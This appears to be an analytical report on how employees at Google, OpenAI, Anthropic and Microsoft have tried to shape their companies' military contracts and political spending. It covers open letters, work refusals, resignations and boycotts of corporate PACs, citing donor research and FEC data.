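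OpenAI has kept its new position so far. It backed an independent auditing bill in California at the last minute, and in September Lehane said the company supported two bipartisan bills that would force AI labs to accept independent audits. The Hugging Face break-in in July had given OpenAI even more reason to support audits, and executives at several companies were adapting to a public backlash, according to people close to them. After July, staff pressure, legislative pressure and the company's own embarrassment all pushed OpenAI toward supporting audits, so the later endorsements are weak evidence of the influence of any one of them.

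OpenAI's change of position also drew criticism in Washington. Curi reports that policymakers were frustrated with AI companies that opposed proposals at some points and supported them at others. A person close to the administration said that OpenAI no longer led on policy and that its researchers had "neutered" it. A White House official disagreed and called the company an incredible partner. The complaint about the researchers is indirect evidence that they have real influence, though the person who made it may have blamed them because OpenAI was less cooperative than that person wanted.

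### Leading the Future softens its line

LTF's position moved in the same direction as OpenAI's. In 2025, LTF and Build American AI ran a $10 million campaign for federal preemption, a national law that would override state AI laws. In 2026, Build American AI endorsed SB 315, and LTF came to support New York's RAISE Act despite its campaign against Bores. LTF denies that it ever wanted to block all regulation and says it supports federal rules.

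OpenAI's staff could have contributed to this only indirectly, by changing OpenAI's position or making LTF worry about losing Brockman's money. Transformer describes LTF as caught between two sources of support. Andreessen Horowitz has long argued against state AI laws, and another group it backs opposed both SB 315 and the RAISE Act. If LTF had just been following its largest donors, it would have opposed the bills too. Some influence from OpenAI's side is therefore plausible, whether it came from Brockman, from Lehane's public positions or from LTF's guess about what would keep them happy.

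Public opinion is at least as good an explanation. Voters were turning against AI, LTF needed a reply to the charge that it opposed every rule, and a group gives up very little by endorsing a bill that has already passed. Build American AI didn't support SB 315 until it had cleared the legislature. An endorsement in April would have mattered much more, because legislators were still choosing between bills. Meanwhile, LTF's network kept spending to elect candidates who opposed strict AI regulation.

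## Public letters, refusal to work and resignation

OpenAI's staff mostly argued with Brockman and Lehane in private. When private argument fails, employees can publish a letter, refuse to do the work, or resign. Google's staff did all three in 2018 in protest at the company's part in Project Maven, and organisers still compare new campaigns with that one. But Maven was a military contract, and the letters that Google and OpenAI staff signed in 2026 were also about a military contract. The best-known resignations of 2026 were over a contract or the speed of AI development. None of these employees asked a company to change its lobbying or political donations, so their actions are only indirect evidence about campaigns that do.

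### Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded more footage than its analysts could watch. Google's job was to use AI to flag images for people to review, according to SiliconANGLE's *Thousands of Google employees don’t want to help Pentagon wage war* (2018). Most Google employees didn't know about the contract until word spread on an internal mailing list early in 2018. Gizmodo reported it in March.

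Employees raised the contract at a companywide meeting, where Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, defended it. The company later called the work "non-offensive", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*. Critics replied that software for finding things in drone footage could also help aim drone strikes.

By 4 April more than 3,100 employees had signed a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. eWeek's *Google Employees Asking Company to Withdraw From Pentagon AI Project* (2018) reports that dozens of them were senior engineers. They asked him to cancel Maven and adopt a public policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". They warned that the contract would damage the company's brand and "its ability to compete for talent". Microsoft and Amazon did similar work, but the employees argued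 that this made the contract no less risky for Google, which reached directly into billions of people's lives (Common Dreams, 2018).

A spokesman said most people had signed before Google had a chance to explain the project. The number of signatures later passed 4,000, so some people evidently signed even after the explanation.

More than a dozen employees had resigned, according to a Gizmodo report that Asaro cites in a post supporting the protest. Nine engineers in Google's cloud business refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that isolates a customer's computers from outside networks. Google needed the feature to win more sensitive military work, and postponed it after they refused.

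On 1 June Greene told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. Six days later the company published its AI Principles, in which it promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, or for surveillance that broke "internationally accepted norms". Google said it would still work with the military in other ways, as *An open letter to tell Google to commit to not weaponizing its technology* (2018) noted.

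Employees almost certainly caused this. Google met most of both demands within ten weeks of the letter becoming public, and it had been defending the contract until then. Some Pentagon officials drew the same conclusion. In March 2026, the New York Times reported that they were still reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped a contract after staff protests (quoted in Turner, 2026, *Why I Left Google DeepMind*).

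### How long the victory lasted

Maven continued without Google. Palantir took over much of the work, and in 2024 the Pentagon gave it a contract worth up to $480 million to extend the system to more of the armed forces. The protest kept Google out of drone targeting for several years, but it did not stop the Pentagon from using AI for that purpose.

In October 2018 Google dropped a bid for a cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Turner attributes this to the AI Principles, although Google also lacked some of the required government certifications. But Google was soon doing defence work again. In December 2022 it became one of four companies sharing a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, and in July 2025 it won an AI contract worth up to $200 million. It now also sells governments an air-gapped cloud of the kind the nine engineers refused to build.

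Google's ban on weapons lasted six years and eight months. On 4 February 2025 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, co-wrote a post announcing new principles that no longer ruled out weapons or surveillance. Turner says Hassabis later told staff that the principles hadn't changed, because Google still required a project's benefits to substantially outweigh its harms. That rule is much weaker than the ban, because a manager who wants a weapons contract can argue that its benefits are large, which would not have helped under the 2018 wording.

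The protesters had won a published rule but no say over changing it, so Google was free to delete it. An AI company could likewise abandon a promise to stay out of super PACs.

Google also made it harder for employees to organise another protest like the one against Project Maven. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told Beatrice Nolan that the company later shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network (*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, 2026). By 2024, Google was firing employees over sit-ins against Project Nimbus.

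### "We Will Not Be Divided"

In early 2026, Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon ruled out using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to replace such limits with permission for any lawful use. A lawful-use standard would restrict the Pentagon less than it seems to. Legal experts told Beatrice Nolan that the government may buy data about people from commercial brokers, and that having AI analyse it amounts to mass surveillance but is probably legal.

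Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to agree or be labelled a "supply chain risk". It refused, the Pentagon applied the label, and Anthropic sued.

While Anthropic was still deciding, the Pentagon was also negotiating with Google and OpenAI. On the Thursday, employees of both companies published an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided". Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reports that they wanted their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. The Decoder counted 175 signatories from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI early on. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* puts the eventual total at almost a thousand.

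The signatories thought the Pentagon was using each company's fear that the other would give in, a strategy that they said "only works if none of us know where the others stand". Suppose OpenAI would refuse if it were confident that Google would too. If it expects Google to accept, it accepts as well, because by refusing it would lose the contract and prevent nothing. Google reasons the same way about OpenAI, and both sign terms that neither wanted. Reliable information about the other side could prevent this, but the letter only showed each company what some of the other's employees thought. Executives would decide, and they could still undercut each other. Elon Musk's xAI was also willing to sign.

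That Friday, Sam Altman said OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) reports that the company hoped to enforce them by keeping control of its monitoring systems, having researchers with security clearances track how the models were used, and running the models only in the cloud, which would keep them out of the weapons themselves. Later that day, OpenAI announced a deal allowing all lawful uses. It said the contract protected the same red lines, but some analysts found wide loopholes.

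Employees and customers objected to the deal, and some customers boycotted ChatGPT. Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned (Fortune, 2026). Altman called the deal "sloppy and opportunistic", apologised for it and promised to renegotiate parts of it. In early March he announced extra wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, told Beatrice Nolan in May that the contract did seem to guarantee against certain kinds of domestic mass surveillance, but that clauses OpenAI hadn't published might undermine this.

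Pressure from staff probably helped improve the surveillance terms of OpenAI's contract, though only after OpenAI had signed it. The company was also losing customers, so the change can't be credited to staff alone.

On 27 April, more than 560 Google employees published a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified military work. Within hours, news came out that Google had signed a classified deal with the Pentagon, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. The deal lets the Pentagon use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". Under the contract, the Pentagon "should not" use them for mass surveillance at home, or for autonomous weapons that people don't adequately oversee, but experts say this wording doesn't bind the Pentagon. eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* reports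 that Google has no right to veto the government's lawful operational decisions and must help adjust its safety filters when the government asks.

Bullock and another specialist, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, both considered Google's terms weaker than OpenAI's. Google said it was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" supporting national security. It has announced no changes to the contract since, although the letter had about a thousand signatures by early May. The organisers said "Maven is not over" and promised to keep going, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*.

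### Why the 2018 letter achieved more

| | Maven letter, 2018 | "We Will Not Be Divided", February 2026 | Letter to Pichai, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | Over 4,000 | Nearly 1,000, at two companies | About 1,000 by May |
| Decision at stake | Whether to keep one contract | Which uses to allow | Whether to do any classified work |
| Time left | About a year until renewal | One day until OpenAI's deal | A few hours at most |
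| Did the customer need new work from signatories? | Yes, from some | Mostly no | Mostly no |
| What followed | Google let the contract lapse | OpenAI signed, then changed some wording | Google signed |

Timing explains much of the difference. The Maven protesters had months to collect names, resign in small groups and embarrass the company before the contract came up for renewal. The employees who wrote to Pichai in April 2026 didn't know their deadline, because Google never told its staff that it was negotiating. A DeepMind researcher told Beatrice Nolan that some colleagues hadn't heard of the deal, or of the letter, even after Google signed.

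The demands also differed in how easily management could appear to meet them. The Maven demand left little room for this, because Google either had the contract or didn't. The February signatories cared about permitted uses, which let OpenAI accept the Pentagon's terms while saying it had kept the red lines. They might have done better to specify the wording that would satisfy them, such as limits that bound the Pentagon and a right for the company to suspend service if the Pentagon broke them. The April demand was clear but very broad. Turner signed the letter even though he thought refusing all classified work was the wrong line to draw, and other signatories probably thought so too.

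Refusing to work was also a more effective threat in 2018. Google still had engineering to do for the military, and nine people held up part of it. In 2026 the Pentagon wanted general-purpose models that already existed. If every signatory had stopped work in April, they would have delayed the next version of Gemini, Google's main AI model, but the Pentagon could have kept using the current one. That delay would hurt Google badly, probably more than losing the contract. But causing it would take far more people, and management may doubt that they would go through with it.

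Names on a public letter matter because management can look up who signed. "We Will Not Be Divided" let people sign anonymously, which protected them and probably brought in more signatures, but hid how many of them would be hard for Google or OpenAI to replace. Some Pentagon officials did worry that March about a court brief supporting Anthropic, which Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, had signed by name. Only 18 people from Google DeepMind signed it, but the officials feared that Google might agree to a deal and then pull out, as it had in 2018.

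The newest feature of the February letter was that employees of different companies signed it together. This countered an excuse that Google's management later used, which was that every other company had agreed. The joint letter would have worked better if staff at xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had also signed. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* notes that on 1 May the Pentagon named eight companies with agreements covering AI on its classified networks. The Pentagon therefore no longer depended on any one of them.

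A letter about political spending would have some advantages over these. A gift to a super PAC is a specific decision, and the recipient sometimes reveals when it expects the money, as LTF did with Brockman's second $25 million. A letter to Brockman in February 2026 would therefore have had a deadline. The signatories would have no related work to withhold, though, so who signed would matter even more. The nearest precedent is the Google staff letter of November 2019, but its request about political money was buried among other demands.

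### Resigning over the Pentagon contract

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, tried many other approaches before he resigned. In January 2026 he began looking for a way to make Google stop selling cloud services to US immigration agencies, and in February he turned to the Pentagon deal. Google had already ignored a large petition about immigration, and he doubted that it would care if a hundred ordinary engineers quit. He thought it might care if ten people who were very hard to replace did, and later decided that Jeff Dean alone might be enough.

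Dean had signed a public pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner wanted him to tell Pichai that he would leave if Google signed, and organised a petition to show Dean that he had support. Turner posted about the Pentagon in a DeepMind discussion channel, noted who responded with a heart, and wrote to them privately. About 250 people signed within a day or two. Several senior employees also signalled that they would back Dean if he acted, but Turner avoided a plan that needed all of them. Google could break up a group by offering a few members large retention bonuses, and the rest would have little reason to go through with the plan.

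Over lunch on 17 March, Turner proposed that Dean head a new body to review government contracts. His 25-page draft included some concessions. Google's cloud business would get two of the seven seats, and the body could delay a contract by no more than ten days. Management could overrule it, but would have to disclose this in a yearly report to all AI staff. Dean didn't take up the idea. Hassabis referred the draft to two senior policy people, but Turner never received an assessment. Other managers kept telling him that Google would never accept such a deal.

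Turner argues that a real threat to leave should have won at least one binding limit, and so thinks Dean could have stopped the contract but didn't try. That is plausible, but Pichai may have valued the contract, or feared the Pentagon, enough to risk losing Dean. Dean left in August, the same week Hassabis stepped down as chief executive. Nolan (2026) reports in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that several other prominent researchers left too. No public evidence connects Dean's departure to the Pentagon, and it came too late to influence the signing.

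Turner's resignation had the same problem, because he left after Google had signed. He published his account on 15 July, eleven weeks after the deal became public. Throughout the campaign he had avoided reporters, even off the record, because he wanted to change the company from the inside and to treat people like Dean fairly. That may well have got him the lunch, but it also meant that Google faced less public criticism while it could still back out, whereas OpenAI faced plenty and reopened its contract.

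When Turner wrote his essay, he knew of only one other person who had left over the deal, René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for Android security. Collins (2026) reported Mayrhofer's resignation in June in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*.

The day after the Pentagon contract became public, Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind in London, stopped working by combining sick leave with holiday. Biddle (2026) calls this a personal sick-out in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. Liguori resigned in October and sent colleagues a letter urging them to "stay human". She had joined DeepMind to work on routing power through electricity grids. If her absence slowed anything, it was probably peaceful research, since she wasn't working on the Pentagon's systems. Work refusals at frontier labs commonly face this difficulty, because the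 employees who object most strongly to a contract often don't work on it.

The BBC reported in October that other DeepMind staff had left or were preparing to leave. Google has not said that any of these departures affected its plans. Turner mentions that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review, so objections inside the company may still block some projects. It is unclear whether the protests influenced Google's decision to stop bidding.

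After failing to get Google to change, Turner put some of his own money into trying to change the law. Mission Local reports that four DeepMind employees donated roughly $19,000 to the congressional campaign of Scott Wiener, the author of a California AI safety bill, and that at least half of it came from Turner.

### Resigning to warn the public

The resignations at Anthropic and OpenAI that autumn had a different purpose. Jacob Coxon, who had helped train models at both companies, announced on 8 September that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that the companies were racing towards AI that could improve itself and were "gambling with our lives". His post had over 150 million views within two days, according to Forlini (2026).

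Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, and his shares there would have started to vest after six. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation" (*Scoop*, 2026). People often suspect AI companies of exaggerating dangers to make their products sound impressive, so giving up the shares made him easier to believe. He still owned shares in OpenAI.

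The researcher who quit Anthropic didn't accuse it of a particular wrong. He told Axios that he hadn't seen it compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would make companies cut corners later. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, but never fake. He therefore identified no decision for Anthropic to reverse. Forlini complained that he hadn't told the public what to do either.

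David Robinson's complaint was mainly about how OpenAI works. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 of the company's launches, and after three and a half years he was one of its longest-serving employees. In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, he wrote that OpenAI's "culture is broken". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his main argument, which is about iterative deployment, OpenAI's term for releasing a system, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. Robinson argued that this approach guarantees occasional failures, which get bigger as the systems become more capable.

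*OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026) reports that Robinson thought frontier labs needed the rigour of a nuclear plant. OpenAI answered that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Robinson blamed the rush from launch to launch, so a new rule wouldn't have satisfied him, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the company had made the change he wanted.

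| | Alex Turner | Jacob Coxon | David Robinson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Objected to | A signed military contract | A race between companies | Too little care before launches |
| Could the employer have met the objection with one decision? | Yes, by refusing the contract | No | No |
| Aimed at political spending or lobbying? | No | No | No |

Coxon reached by far the largest audience, which included colleagues. Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team two weeks earlier to join METR, the outside evaluator. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he says that Coxon's resignation made him want to explain his own sooner. A public resignation may persuade others to speak publicly even if the employer ignores it. It might also help a legislator trying to pass a safety bill, though it would be very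 difficult to show that one post changed a vote.

### Should safety-minded staff leave?

On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, one of the researchers who developed modern deep learning, told employees of frontier AI companies who "truly prioritize safety" that it was time to quit. Writing in Transformer, he argued that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with their aim of releasing the next model (*If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio, 2026). He also doubted that governments would regulate in time.

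Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design, where employees who quit could go. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. Bengio says openly that groups like his need more people. He therefore has an interest in whether employees do as he asks, but his request is also more practical than asking them to quit with nowhere to go.

A common objection to resigning is that it gives up influence inside the company, and Bengio partly agrees. He accepts that employees have "vastly more information and resources" than the public to do good with. They may learn of a dangerous launch or a planned donation months before outsiders do, and they can object in the meeting where the decision is made. OpenAI's staff got a written answer from Brockman about LTF because they were his colleagues, and he would be very unlikely to send one to former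 employees.

Turner has heard the argument that staying keeps "a seat at the table", and he thinks Google has tested it. Hassabis, Dean and other signatories of the 2018 weapons pledge had seats, but Google still signed a contract with no binding limits on weapons. He also thinks that people who stay after a company crosses their own stated line teach everyone that their next pledge means little. His argument is strong against those executives but much weaker against a junior researcher who made no pledge and never had a seat.

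Some insiders seem to have stopped trying to use their influence. Coxon told Time that many of his colleagues had accepted the race as inevitable and focused on making their own work as safe as they could. Someone in that position gives up very little influence by leaving. But outsiders stay silent too. Turner says that when he asked Bengio in February for a public statement on the Pentagon's demands, Bengio's office declined without giving a reason.

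Whether to resign should depend on the job. An employee who can delay an unsafe launch, or who drafts what the company tells legislators, has a strong reason to stay, especially if a replacement would be more compliant. That reason is weaker for someone whose objections are ignored and whose work mainly makes the models more capable. Either employee could first make a specific request and set a date for deciding whether to stay, which would at least give the company a reason to respond.

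If Bengio persuaded only the most safety-minded employees to leave, the companies would lose the people most likely to sign the next letter, and outside groups would lose their contacts. METR can investigate a lab much more thoroughly when an employee is willing to explain what happened. Tomek Korbak did this at OpenAI until the company fired him.

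## Withholding money from the company's own PAC

An employee loses nothing by cancelling her payroll deduction to the company's PAC, whereas she would lose her job by resigning and might lose it by signing a public letter. Cancelling also takes away money that the company can't legally replace. But the PAC is the only political fund that employees can shrink this way, and at a frontier lab it is a very small part of the political budget.

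### What the rules let employees do

Each donor may give the company's PAC at most $5,000 a year, so a billionaire founder can give it no more than an engineer can. The PAC may give a candidate up to $5,000 for a primary and $5,000 for a general election.

Federal regulations (eCFR, *Corporate and Labor Organization Activity*) forbid a PAC to use money obtained by force, job discrimination or financial reprisal, or by threatening any of these. This gives employees who refuse to contribute clearer protection than most employees have when they sign a letter, but the rules don't mention persuading colleagues to refuse.

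A company can usually tell which of its engineers give to its PAC. The arrangement that hides non-donors' names covers only employees whom the company may solicit just twice a year, and most engineers are not in that group. Many researchers have no donation to withhold, because federal law bars foreign nationals without a green card from giving. The ban probably applies to most of Google DeepMind's London staff.

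The company may control the PAC, and its government-relations specialists generally do, according to Political Violence at Glance's *Will Big Business Protect Democracy?* (2022). The regulations also allow a PAC to treat its donors as members and let them choose which candidates to fund, so giving donors a vote would not require a change in the law.

The timing of a boycott also matters, because corporate PACs tend to give the most around the third quarter of an election year, and a PAC with savings can keep giving through a boycott that starts late. Microsoft's PAC had $419,088 in the bank at the end of August 2022 and spent $232,518 in September, more than twice what it raised that month.

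### Microsoft's boycott of 2019

In June 2019 more than 30 Microsoft employees urged colleagues to stop giving to the company's PAC, according to Collective Action in Tech, an archive of tech workers' protests. They objected that donors had no say over who received the money and that some recipients opposed the inclusive values Microsoft advertised. GeekWire found that the PAC had given $10,000 that year to Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader in the Senate, and $2,500 to his Democratic counterpart, Chuck Schumer. The PAC had also given $15,000 to each party's Senate campaign committee.

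Boing Boing's *Microsoft employees want to starve its PAC* (2019), which openly supported the boycott, reported that about 4,000 of Microsoft's 140,000 employees donated to the PAC. The PAC was raising around $920,000 a year, or about $230 per donor. If the 30 organisers each gave the average amount and all stopped, the PAC would lose less than 1 percent of its income.

In response, Fred Humphries, who ran Microsoft's US government affairs, told donors in a leaked memo that the PAC had stopped giving on 1 July and would start again in the autumn. He promised more communication and new advisory councils drawn from employee groups and regional offices, but didn't promise to drop any recipient.

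### After the attack on the Capitol

On 6 January 2021 a mob stormed the US Capitol, and 147 Republican members of Congress voted against certifying Joe Biden's election. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had publicly called for a peaceful transfer of power two days earlier. ITPro's *Microsoft employees criticize the company's political donations* reported that an employee replied that the company might stop funding politicians who wanted to disrupt the transfer.

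Microsoft told staff on 8 January that its PAC had halted all donations. The PAC normally pauses at the start of a new Congress, but this time the company also promised to consult employees before deciding what to do next.

At a staff meeting on 21 January, Smith (2021) said that 20 percent of the PAC's donations over the previous four years had gone to members of Congress who voted against certifying the 2020 election. He admitted that he had sometimes wondered whether Microsoft needed a PAC, but had concluded that it did, "not because the checks are big" but because they got its lobbyists invited to politicians' dinners and weekend retreats. When he later called a legislator about green cards, procurement or tax, he said, the legislator might remember that Microsoft's people had always turned up. His defence is unusually frank, and employees who withhold donations can learn from it that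 the company would miss the access to legislators.

Over the next two weeks, about 300 employees attended six listening sessions. Some of them didn't give to the PAC, so fewer than a tenth of its more than 3,000 donors took part. On 5 February, Humphries (2021) announced in *Changes to political giving* that the PAC would give nothing to the objectors for the whole 2022 election cycle, nor to state officials and organisations that had backed them. Donors who no longer wanted to fund candidates could instead support a new initiative on voting rights and transparency.

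Employees had pressed for this, and Humphries wrote that people at the sessions broadly supported it. The attack was probably the larger cause, since many companies with no known staff campaign also changed their giving that month.

### What happened to the money

The PAC's FEC filings show when donations fell. The monthly averages below come from Microsoft Corporation Political Action Committee's *FEC Form 3X* (2019) and from the reports listed in ProPublica's *Microsoft Corporation Stakeholders Voluntary Pac Msvpac*.

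| Period | Average raised per month |
|---|---|
| January–May 2019, before the boycott | $86,000 |
| October–December 2020 | $70,000 |
| January–August 2021 | $68,000 |
| September 2021–December 2022 | $87,000 |

Most of the fall in receipts came before the Capitol attack. That timing fits the 2019 boycott, although donors may also have stopped for other reasons, such as wanting to give directly to candidates in a presidential year. Receipts didn't recover when Microsoft announced its suspension in February 2021. They rose by a third in September alone, which looks more like the result of a fundraising drive than a gradual return of trust. In 2024 the PAC raised $1.04 million, about the same as in 2022.

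The boycott therefore cost the PAC perhaps a fifth of its income for a year or two. The suspension hardly reduced its spending, which was about $1.76 million in 2021 and 2022, compared with $1.93 million in the previous two years. The PAC could give other politicians the money it would have given the objectors.

The suspension was meant to be temporary. Axios' *Microsoft ends donations to lawmakers who refused to certify election* (2021) noted that normal giving might resume after the election cycle. A list of gifts to the fund of Kevin McCarthy, the House Republican leader and an objector, shows none from Microsoft after July 2020, but it covers only one recipient and may not be current. Microsoft publishes the PAC's gifts every six months, so donors can check which objectors the PAC has supported since 2022.

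The change in who runs the PAC has lasted longer. According to Microsoft's *Public policy engagement*, the PAC's steering committee now includes employees from outside the legal and corporate affairs department, one of them from the employee advisory council. They can object to a recipient before the PAC donates.

### Google's PAC

Google's NetPAC had a similar problem, and Google's staff was more one-sided. About nine in ten Google employees who gave to politicians had only ever given to Democrats, the political scientist Zhao Li said in the Facts About PACs Podcast episode *Internal Dynamics of Business PAC Fundraising* (2021). When Republicans won both chambers of Congress, NetPAC gave them a larger share of its money because they now ran the committees, and employees protested.

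Google's NetPAC also paused donations after the Capitol attack, then ruled out giving in the 2022 cycle to members of Congress who had objected to certifying the presidential election. Google's employees were well placed to embarrass the company, but Microsoft adopted the same policy, so the politics of Google's PAC donors can't fully explain the decision.

### Li's study of donors

Li (2018), in *How Internal Constraints Shape Interest Group Activities*, asked why interest groups give far less to campaigns than the law allows. The usual explanation was that contributions get groups very little in return. Li suspected that PACs also struggle to raise money because they give to both parties to gain access to politicians, which drives away donors who support only one party.

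Li used federal records from 1990 to 2016 covering several thousand business PACs, most of them corporate. She could infer the party of about 270,000 donors from their other gifts, and 77 percent of them had only ever supported one party. She compared Republican and Democratic donors to the same PAC as its giving shifted between the parties. This controls for events that would affect both groups, such as layoffs or a good fundraising drive, and for some people always being more generous than others.

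Donors did withhold money when their PAC favoured the other party, but the effect in donation records is modest. If a PAC moves 20 percent of its gifts from Democrats to Republicans, the estimates in Li's appendix imply that Democratic donors become about 1.5 percentage points less likely, relative to Republican donors, to give an amount large enough for the PAC to itemise. This is roughly a tenth of the usual rate, since donors made such gifts in about 15 percent of the cases Li examined. Another method, which relied on shifts caused by congressional seats changing hands, gave an effect twice as large, but it failed one of Li's checks because some of the change in donors' behaviour came before the shifts.

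Li also ran an experiment on recent PAC donors. Each read two fundraising letters listing nine invented candidates, whose party labels Li varied at random. The amount people said they would give fell by almost 30 percent as the lists included more candidates from the other party. Among people known to have given to a PAC, her estimates imply that about 54 percent would give something if the list mostly matched their politics, and 40 to 43 percent if it mostly didn't. These were stated intentions about imaginary candidates, but about three in four donors knew which party got most of their own PAC's money.

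Lost donations matter because these PACs have little to fall back on. The median PAC in Li's data spent 98.6 percent of what it raised in each election cycle. Li's model has the PAC maximising a simple product:

total benefit = benefit per dollar given × dollars raised

A PAC that wants access to a Republican committee chair may get the most access per dollar by giving heavily to Republicans. But if its donors are mostly Democrats, they will give the PAC less money, and it does better by favoring Republicans less heavily. Donors can therefore influence a PAC's giving without sitting on its board. Li found that donors became more sensitive to party over the three decades studied.

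Li's results concern party, so they don't show whether donors would react to a candidate's vote on AI liability. A lab's staff might object to such a vote, but it is harder to follow than a party label.

### Evidence since 2018

*Can Stakeholders Mobilize Businesses for the Protection of Democracy?* (Li and DiSalvo 2022) covers 280 large companies whose PACs had supported members of Congress who objected to certifying the 2020 election. After the Capitol attack, 36 of the companies promised to stop funding the objectors, 87 paused all federal donations, and the rest made no commitment.

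Companies were more likely to single out the objectors if their employee donors leaned Democratic, their PACs had favoured Democrats, or their Twitter followers leaned left. When Li and DiSalvo put all three measures into one model, only the Twitter measure was still statistically significant, so their results don't show whether companies were responding to employees, to customers or to their managers' own views.

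The form of the promise seems to have mattered a great deal. Nearly all of the 36 companies that promised to give nothing to objectors kept that promise through September 2021, while companies that had paused all giving gradually resumed, including to objectors. Employees can check a promise that names who will get nothing much more easily than a promise to review the criteria for giving.

The objectors may not have suffered much. Li and DiSalvo estimated that each would lose an average of $47,875 over the cycle if the 36 companies kept withholding donations, and found that objectors had come to rely more on small donors and conservative industries. A later study, summarised by PoliSciData, found that Fortune 500 PACs gave significantly less in 2021 and 2022 to legislators who endorsed false claims that the election was stolen, but kept funding them.

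*Corporate America has largely abandoned its post-January 6 promises on democracy*, by the watchdog group CREW, counted more than $174 million in donations from over 2,000 corporate and industry PACs since the Capitol attack. The total includes gifts to Trump and to new members of Congress who had repeated his claims, and many of the PACs had never promised anything. It therefore exaggerates how many companies broke their word, but it does show that business PACs kept giving a lot of money.

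PACs also cut contributions for reasons unrelated to their donors. *The Price of Political Ties*, a 2026 study of gifts to House candidates from 2000 to 2024, found that corporate PACs' contributions to Republicans fell by 70.3 percent after fatal school shootings, though the cuts were selective and temporary. A staff campaign that wins a pause in contributions during a scandal should probably expect the pause to be selective and temporary too, and ask for an end date well beyond the next election.

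### When the company has other money

Corporate PACs gave Senate candidates a total of $14.1 million in 2023 and 2024, according to the FEC's *PAC Contributions to Candidates* (2025). Anthropic's first gift to Public First Action was $20 million. A company that can give that much from its own funds won't change its election strategy because its PAC has lost $200,000.

A super PAC can't fully replace a corporate PAC, because it can't legally give to candidates. If Smith is right about the dinners, losing the PAC would irritate a company's lobbyists much more than you'd expect from the sums involved. Lobbyists or executives could still attend using their own money, but donors who threaten to stop giving have some influence over the people who plan those dinners.

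A boycott can also lead the company to send money to a 501(c)(4) group instead. A corporate PAC's gifts are capped and public, but employees may never find out about gifts to such a group. Li and DiSalvo warn that pressure on PACs could drive corporate influence out of sight in this way. Boycotters therefore have good reason to ask what the company gives to outside groups when they stop giving to its PAC.

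Microsoft would find this switch awkward because it says it doesn't give to super PACs or similar committees, buy its own election ads, or let trade associations use its money for such ads. If it keeps to these policies, its employees could stop giving to its PAC and cut off most of the federal election money the company controls.

### What staff at frontier labs could withhold

OpenAI's employees have no such option, since OpenAI said in June 2026 that it had no employee-funded PAC.

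The Washington Examiner expected Anthropic's PAC, AnthroPAC, to support House and Senate candidates in both parties who share Anthropic's aims on federal AI policy. By mid-October it had raised $403,937, which is 39 percent of what Microsoft's far larger workforce gave its PAC in all of 2024. If the money comes from fairly few people giving large amounts, as it may, a couple of dozen donors could seriously reduce the PAC's funding by stopping.

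They would be damaging a very small part of Anthropic's political budget.

| Anthropic's political money, 2026 | Amount | Could employees withhold it? |
|---|---|---|
| Two gifts to Public First Action | $40 million | No |
| Federal lobbying, January–June | $3.53 million | No |
| AnthroPAC receipts to 14 October | $403,937 | Yes, before they give it |

The PAC accounts for 0.9 percent of the total in the table, or 1 percent of the PAC and the two gifts combined. About 970 employees would have to give the $5,000 maximum, and then be willing to stop giving, for employees to control a tenth of the table's total.

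Employees supply all the money that Anthropic can steer into direct gifts to federal candidates. A donor who dislikes a recipient therefore has a strong case for a say in who gets the money, and could offer to keep giving if AnthroPAC let its donors vote on recipients. A donor who dislikes the $40 million in other gifts has much less to bargain with, although she could refuse to give until Anthropic published the terms of those gifts.

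If all of Meta's employees stopped donating to the company's PAC, it wouldn't affect the super PACs Meta backs or the money Meta set aside for state races. Similarly, a boycott by donors to Nvidia's PAC wouldn't reduce the company's lobbying budget. At companies like these, employees who want to affect the larger sums have to persuade the executives who approve them.

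## Donating to opposing political groups

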